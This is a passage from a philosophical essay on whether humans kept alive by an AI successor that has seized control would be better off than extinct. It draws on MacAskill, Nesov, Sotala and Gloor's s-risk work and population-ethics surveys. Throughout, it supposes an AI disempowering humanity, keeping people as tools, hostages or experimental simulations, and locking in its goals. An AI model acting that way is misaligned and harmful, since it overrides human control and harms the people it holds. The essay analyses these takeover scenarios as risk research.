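William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which the chance of survival is 80% and survivors would get a future 10% as good as the best. These figures are close to what he believes. The expected value is then 8% of the best future's value. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, whereas making sure that survivors got the best future would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

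By these figures, the town is missing less. If people who kept control could expect only a tenth of the best future, a successor that locked them up would be taking only that tenth. Most people also have in mind a more modest good future than MacAskill's best. He says that people asked to imagine a utopia tend to describe their own society with its worst faults removed and plenty of what they already want. He thinks the gap between that utopia and the best achievable future could be far bigger than the gap between today and that utopia.

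This depends on value continuing to rise with scale or with discoveries that nobody can yet imagine. If value has a low ceiling, the common idea of utopia could be close to the best possible future, and then the town's lack of freedom would be a much bigger problem than its lack of galaxies.

Vladimir Nesov thinks losing the galaxies would matter. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he expects AIs to leave people comfortable but with only a tiny share of the four billion galaxies within reach. People's minds could never match those of the AIs in charge, partly because only a limited amount of matter, and so of computing power, fits around a single star. People's resources would also run out sooner. Long after the last stars have burned out, whoever has the most left can live longest, while people with a small reserve will have to shrink in number or stop living.

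But a tiny share could still be enormous. Turchin asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on people. If it controlled one galaxy, that would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. With ten billion people at each star, there would be 100,000 times as many people as on a full Earth. If the AI kept to the same fraction as it spread, people would get more. On most bounded views, very little would be missing. Total utilitarians would still say that the other 99.9999% was lost, unless the AI filled it with something good.

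A population of ten billion growing by 1% a year would outgrow even 100,000 suns in under 1,200 years. The whole galaxy would give it room to grow for about another 1,400 years. Every future has a limit like this, including the best one, but in a good human future people would decide for themselves what to do as they approached it.

If people had stayed in control, they would also have had plenty of time to claim more of the universe. According to *The precipice*, the universe's expansion puts about one part in five billion of it out of our reach each year. If humanity spent 1,000 years working out how to build AI safely, as Nesov would like, it would lose one part in five million. It would lose about five million times as much if an AI took control and kept all but a millionth.

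Nesov's sliver and Turchin's 100,000 stars are both what people would get from an AI that cares about them a little or behaves as if it did. An AI that kept people only because they were useful would give them much less. At Turchin's figure of ten tons of habitat per person, a backup crew of 10,000 would need 100,000 tons of material, about the weight of a large aircraft carrier.

### Who has lost it?

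If the successor filled the rest of the universe with happy, thoughtful minds, a total utilitarian might think that little had gone wrong. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a successor that people built.

Ord's definition refers to humanity, but it could similarly include AI successors. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. The post also considers a broader definition, the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the universe, but expresses doubt that it quite works either.

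Nesov's "future of humanity" could contain few biological humans or none, and many of its minds may never have been human. But he excludes alien AIs unless people within that future understand them properly and, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it. By his test, a successor that seized power wouldn't count as humanity's heir just because it was clever or even happy.

The successors' own lives may or may not offset the loss. A civilisation of machines with no feelings might produce wonders but contain nobody who enjoyed them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successors would have lives as good as the best that humans could have had, on the same scale, and that otherwise their lives are worth nothing. The expected value of the future is then 10% of the value of the best future, which equals MacAskill's rough figure for humans who survive. On those numbers, a total utilitarian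 would have no reason to prefer human control.

However, this successor keeps humans only for what they can do for it, which is some evidence of how it would treat other minds. It might create billions of thinking servants and treat them the same way. That wouldn't prove its civilisation was bad overall, since humans keep pigs in crates but also love their children. But the 10% should be lower if most of the minds in its empire would be tools like the gardener, rather than members of whatever group it cares about.

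Even if the successors lived splendid lives, humans would still have lost what was theirs. Settlers in California killed nearly all of the Yahi, Ishi's people. About 39 million people live in the state now, many of them well. The world may have gained from modern California, but other people's happiness didn't repay the Yahi for losing almost everything, because none of it went to them. A good machine civilisation could likewise make up for the loss to the universe, as a total utilitarian measures it, without giving anything back to the people under the dome.

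### Seven thousand languages

People now speak about 7,000 languages. A town of 10,000 would probably speak one, or perhaps a handful. The successor could keep recordings of the others, but nobody would grow up speaking them. Religions, cuisines and styles of music would vanish in the same way, and adding more people later would not bring them back.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for leaving the loss of ways of being human out of his philosophy. It argues that genocide already fits his definition of a lasting constraint on humanity's potential, because it aims to remake the human condition permanently by removing some of those ways from the Earth. Bostrom's paper treats genocide as a terminal harm to the people it targets, but classes it as a local disaster. If the chapter is right, a successor could cause an existential catastrophe by choosing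 which peoples to keep, even before the population had fallen very far.

A larger population would not necessarily preserve more of a good human future. Ten billion people raised by the successor on one curriculum could be less varied than a million people living in scattered valleys. If the successor kept humans as a backup crew, they would all have to understand the same manuals, so it would have some reason to educate them alike.

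Discovery would suffer too, even in a town with good schools. Suppose the gardener's daughter spends 30 years proving a theorem that the successor proved in its first afternoon. She has still understood something difficult, and her pleasure in it is real. But she hasn't added to what is known about mathematics, and if the successor hides its results, she will wrongly believe she has. Captivity is only partly to blame, because machines could solve most problems first in any future with superintelligent AI. Nesov, describing how well an AI could look after people, warns against solving so many problems that they have no meaningful challenges left. A keeper that cared about people might leave some problems open for their sake, whereas a self-interested one would do so only if it wanted to see what people came up with.

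The hardest loss to measure is the chance to find out that we were wrong about what to want. In 1800, about four in ten children died before they were five, and slavery was legal across most of the Americas. If a keeper had frozen human society then, most people would have said they wanted better harvests and fewer wars, and a generous keeper might have provided both. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask for anaesthetics or recorded music, and many slave owners would have said that nothing needed to change.

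We may be making mistakes just as large, so MacAskill says people should not commit to any particular picture of the ideal future. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of society from which people can steer towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He suggests that it would have very little existential risk, many moral views flourishing side by side, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions.

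The domed town would fail most of these tests. The sealed reserve could do better, because its people could abolish a cruel custom or change their minds about God without asking anyone. They would, however, have few neighbours to learn from. The capped Earth could have thousands of moral traditions and excellent parliaments, and might make as much moral progress in the next 200 years as people have made since 1800. But if its citizens concluded that the best future lay in settling other star systems, or in becoming something wiser than human, they would need the successor's permission to pursue it.

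## Could being kept be worse than extinction?

The commenter who doubted that the 2023 open letter would secure lives worth living found its approach disturbing because, if it worked, it might save people from extinction but leave them suffering.

The worst outcomes of this kind are called suffering risks, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as one that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The gardener's town of 10,000 would probably be too small to qualify. Even if everyone in it was miserable for a billion years, that would be about 125 billion people, not many more than have already lived, and the suffering so far includes that of animals too. The capped Earth could easily qualify. If 1% of its people had terrible lives,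 they would outnumber everyone who has ever lived by more than 10,000 to one.

But a small town could be worse than extinction if the bad in its people's lives outweighed the good. Sotala and Gloor also describe what they call a pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live, so better times later would not make up for the suffering.

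### How usefulness could turn into misery

The most obvious danger is experiments, which might be run on simulated humans. Sotala and Gloor discuss Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might simulate humans in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroy them. A successor could copy simulated people as easily as any other file, so it might keep far more of them than humans with bodies. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that a successor might not relieve their suffering, because doing so would make the simulation less accurate or be too much trouble.

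Neglect could be as bad. DiGiovanni compares it to slavery, where much of the suffering, apart from punishments, was a side effect of owners making people work while ignoring their welfare. Bostrom points out that nobody knows whether happy minds would always be the most productive. If anxious people repaired machines more carefully, a successor might keep them anxious. The economist Robin Hanson expects hard-working simulated people to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on happiness and productivity happening to coincide.

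A successor could also use people as hostages. If another AI cared about humans and controlled a star that the successor wanted, the successor could threaten to torture people unless it got the star. It might carry out the threat to show that it wasn't bluffing. Both AIs would then be worse off than if they had reached a deal, but DiGiovanni notes that human wars happen for similar reasons. This is a serious problem for people kept as a signal, because the more an audience cares about them, the more a successor could gain by threatening them.

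All these dangers would be worse if people could not leave or die. In one survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most seriously ill hospital patients rated being bedridden, or needing a feeding tube, as worse than death. They were mostly imagining these conditions, but some people choose euthanasia where it is legal. A successor that needed its caretakers would have a reason to forbid euthanasia. If it could also cure ageing, a miserable caretaker might have to live for 800 years instead of 80.

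### The case for staying alive

Most successors would gain nothing from cruelty for its own sake. DiGiovanni says that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, and that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. A successor that never cared about people might even be safer in one respect than an AI that its makers had nearly taught to care, because it would have no concern for human welfare that a small mistake could reverse. An AI with that concern reversed would try to increase suffering. A bug at OpenAI once caused a similar reversal, making a language model favour the outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them.

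People who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy", a phrase Sotala and Gloor quote from a 2017 essay by Ben West. Factory farms, for instance, might disappear if growing meat from cells became more efficient. Likewise, a lazy successor would replace suffering human workers once machines could do the job better, but it might then have no reason to keep them alive. Until then, the workers would suffer as a side effect of being useful, as Vladimir Nesov says farmed animals do.

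People can find much to value in living conditions that look terrible from outside. Biswas-Diener and Diener, in *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, interviewed 186 homeless people in Calcutta, California and a tent camp in Oregon. Average life satisfaction was slightly negative among the Americans but positive among the people living on Calcutta's pavements. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people in Calcutta's slums were on average slightly dissatisfied with their lives overall but satisfied with many parts of them. One mother who had lost two daughters spoke of her joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery.

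This doesn't show how many of these lives were worth living. People may be dissatisfied with their lives and still be very glad to have them, or rate their lives highly despite being in pain most days. Sotala and Gloor also cite evidence that satisfaction goes with material prosperity, while day-to-day feelings depend more on autonomy, respect and having people to count on in an emergency. A keeper could provide plenty of food and medicine without providing any of those three. The Calcutta findings are therefore more encouraging about life in a poor village in the sealed reserve than about life in a well-equipped laboratory.

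Survival would also keep some languages, songs and customs in use, which recordings cannot do. People who value culture and memory for their own sake therefore have a reason to prefer survival even if human lives contain roughly as much suffering as happiness. It is harder to see how preserving culture could make up for a life of torture, especially to the person living it.

### Children made for a purpose

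The case against survival depends largely on people who don't exist yet. If the town lasted 10,000 years, fewer than 1% of the people who ever lived there would be founders. The successor would have created the rest, or let them be born, because it had a use for them.

In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who take a slaveholder's money to have a child and hand it over to him. The child's life will be restricted but worth living, and like the child bred to be calm, this child would not otherwise exist. Kavka still thought the deal was wrong and suggested extending Kant's rule to forbid creating people merely as a means.

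Many parents have had children partly to work on the farm or look after them in old age, and few people think they were wrong to. But those parents usually love their children, and the children can eventually leave. A successor would not love the people it kept or let them leave. On Kavka's view, it would wrong the gardener's daughter by creating her, even if she was glad to be alive.

Parfit's reasoning about the gangster implies that an AI successor's selfish motives wouldn't in themselves make it wrong to create a person. The successor could still wrong her by treating her badly afterwards. If her life contained more suffering than good, nearly everyone could agree that the successor should not have created her.

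A successor that designed people from scratch might also leave out much of what makes life enjoyable. Sotala and Gloor discuss the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses. Fear makes people flee, for example, while joy makes them playful, which helps them build skills and friendships. A successor that wanted fixed responses from its workers, and didn't want them to gain power, might give them fear and very little joy.

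### How many bad lives would be too many?

A simple calculation makes the comparison more precise. Let a good life be worth 1, a bad life −k and no life 0, so a bad life is k times as bad as a good life is good. If b is the share of bad lives, the average life is worth

*(1 − b) − kb*

and keeping people is better than extinction only if this is above zero, which means that

*b < 1/(1 + k)*

| k | Share of bad lives must be below | Bad lives at the limit, in a town of 10,000 |
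|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 3 | 25% | 2,500 |
| 10 | About 9% | About 909 |
| 100 | About 1% | About 99 |

If k is 10, a town where 9,000 people flourish and 1,000 are miserable is worse than no town at all.

The value of k depends partly on how intense the suffering is and how long it lasts. If bad lives lasted ten times as long as good ones because the successor wouldn't let people die, k might rise from 1 to 10 without any change in moral outlook.

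The same formula works for probabilities. If the successor would treat everyone alike, b can be the chance that it treats them all badly. But the number of people in each outcome matters too. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a happy town of 10,000 and a 1% chance of ten million suffering simulations. The expected number of bad lives is then 100,000, compared with 9,900 good ones, so extinction would be better even if k is 1. This assumes extinction would prevent the simulations, which it might not. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* describes a scenario in which an AI sells its records of humanity to aliens, who then run digital copies of people for their own purposes.

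Surveys give some idea of what value of k people would accept. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said about 75% had to be happy for the world to be better than no world, which implies a k of about 3.

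Participants may just have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran another version with a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy ones at −100, participants on average wanted 72% of people to be happy. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy ones at −1, they wanted 62%, although 1% would have been enough to balance the sum. When the happy people were at +1 and the unhappy ones at −100, they wanted only 82%, although balancing the sum would have taken 99%. Many participants were probably not doing this kind of calculation.

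David Reinstein summarises two reviews of the study that raise similar doubts. One reviewer thought the wording might have produced the result, and suggested also asking what share of unhappy people would make the world bad overall. The other objected that an average of many different moral views may not be anybody's view.

The answer also changes a great deal when people have to create the world themselves. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people asked to push a button that would create a new world wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one. They may have been reluctant to be responsible for someone's misery. If so, a k of 100 is better evidence on whether a successor should create people than on whether people already alive should want to survive.

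A high k also has awkward consequences for today's world. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed preference for avoiding suffering to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds a negative total for humanity. If 5% of people have bad lives, any k above 19 implies that it would be better if nobody existed. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to choose a lower k for the kept population too.

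### If suffering matters more, or good lives add nothing

Classical utilitarians give equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight, so for them k depends only on how bad the bad lives are. Prioritarians, who think it matters more to help people the worse off they are, would use a higher k. Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. For them k is infinite, and a single tortured person would make the town worse than extinction.

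This doesn't mean they would approve of killing everyone. Many people think an outcome can be better without anyone having the right to bring it about, and killing people violates their rights even if their lives are bad.

The sum changes differently for people who think adding good lives has no value. One common version of this view, which philosophers call the asymmetry, holds that creating someone with a bad life is bad but creating someone with a good life is only neutral. The happy children in the town would then add nothing to the sum, and only the founders' survival would weigh against the bad lives.

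Suppose each of the 10,000 founders gains 40 good years by surviving, or half of an 80-year life. Together they gain the equivalent of 5,000 good lives. About 125 people are born each year. If 1% of them have bad lives, and each bad life counts as much as 10 good ones (k = 10), the town adds harm equal to 12.5 good lives each year. After 400 years that harm would cancel the founders' gain, and the total would continue to worsen for as long as the successor kept the town going.

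Most people don't seem to hold this view. In a survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, about 15% thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision to have it. The philosopher David Benatar goes further than the asymmetry and thinks it would be better if there were no more people. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts him with Derek Parfit, who believed that our descendants might make the future very good.

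### The chance of getting out

Parfit's hope could apply even to a miserable town if its people might one day be free. During the Cold War, people argued about a similar choice between Soviet rule and nuclear war. *Quick and the Dead*, an article from the time, describes British campaigners who wanted the West to disarm and risk "temporary dominance" by the Soviet Union. Their case depended heavily on that dominance eventually ending.

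Bertrand Russell, one of those campaigners, recalled a dispute with the American philosopher Sidney Hook, who thought it would be better for the human race to end than for Russia to rule the world. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive, it may be much better than the past. *To the Summit-Reluctantly* reports a different objection from Hannah Arendt, who thought you may choose death over the loss of liberty for yourself but can't make that choice for the whole human race.

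Hook (1962) doubted that people could win their freedom back. Resistance to Hitler had relied on countries that were still free or hostile to him. A Communist government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community hiding resistance members unless they were handed over. It could also set up a fake resistance to trap the real one.

The Soviet Union never had that monopoly, and it collapsed in 1991. Hook's argument fits an AI successor much better, since it would have no human enemies outside its power and could watch everyone. It would also outlast any dictator. DiGiovanni points out that an AI judges changes to itself by the goals it already has, so it will tend to keep those goals and pass them on to the AIs that replace it.

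Still, a successor might break down, lose to a kinder rival, or sell its people to one. Its goals might also change by accident, for better or worse.

Even a small chance of escape could make survival better than extinction. Suppose everyone in the town has a bad life, k is 10, and the town lasts for a billion years unless people escape early. If they escape, ten billion people at a time live good lives on Earth for the same billion years. The free future would have a million times as many people as the captive one, so survival is better on the total view if the chance of escape is above about one in 100,000. But if the successor kept ten billion people in misery, the two futures would be the same size, and the chance of escape would have to be above about 91%.

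These thresholds depend on the free future being good. If 5% of its people had bad lives, its value would fall by more than half, and the town would need about a one in 45,000 chance of escape. If more than about 9% had bad lives, escape would make the total worse. People who accept the asymmetry would count the relief of those who escaped, but not the billions of happy people born afterwards. Some people also refuse to accept centuries of certain misery for a tiny chance of an enormous reward, as they reject Pascal's wager.

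DiGiovanni discusses a related argument, that humanity should avoid extinction so that people can think further about what matters and then act on it. He replies that survivors would lose this option too if AIs permanently disempowered them.

The chance of escape would also depend on what the successor wanted people for. A backup crew would have the best chance, because it could live without the successor. Hostages would depend on their rescuer defeating the successor before it carried out its threats. Simulated people would have the worst chance, since they could exist only on the successor's computers and would die if those failed.
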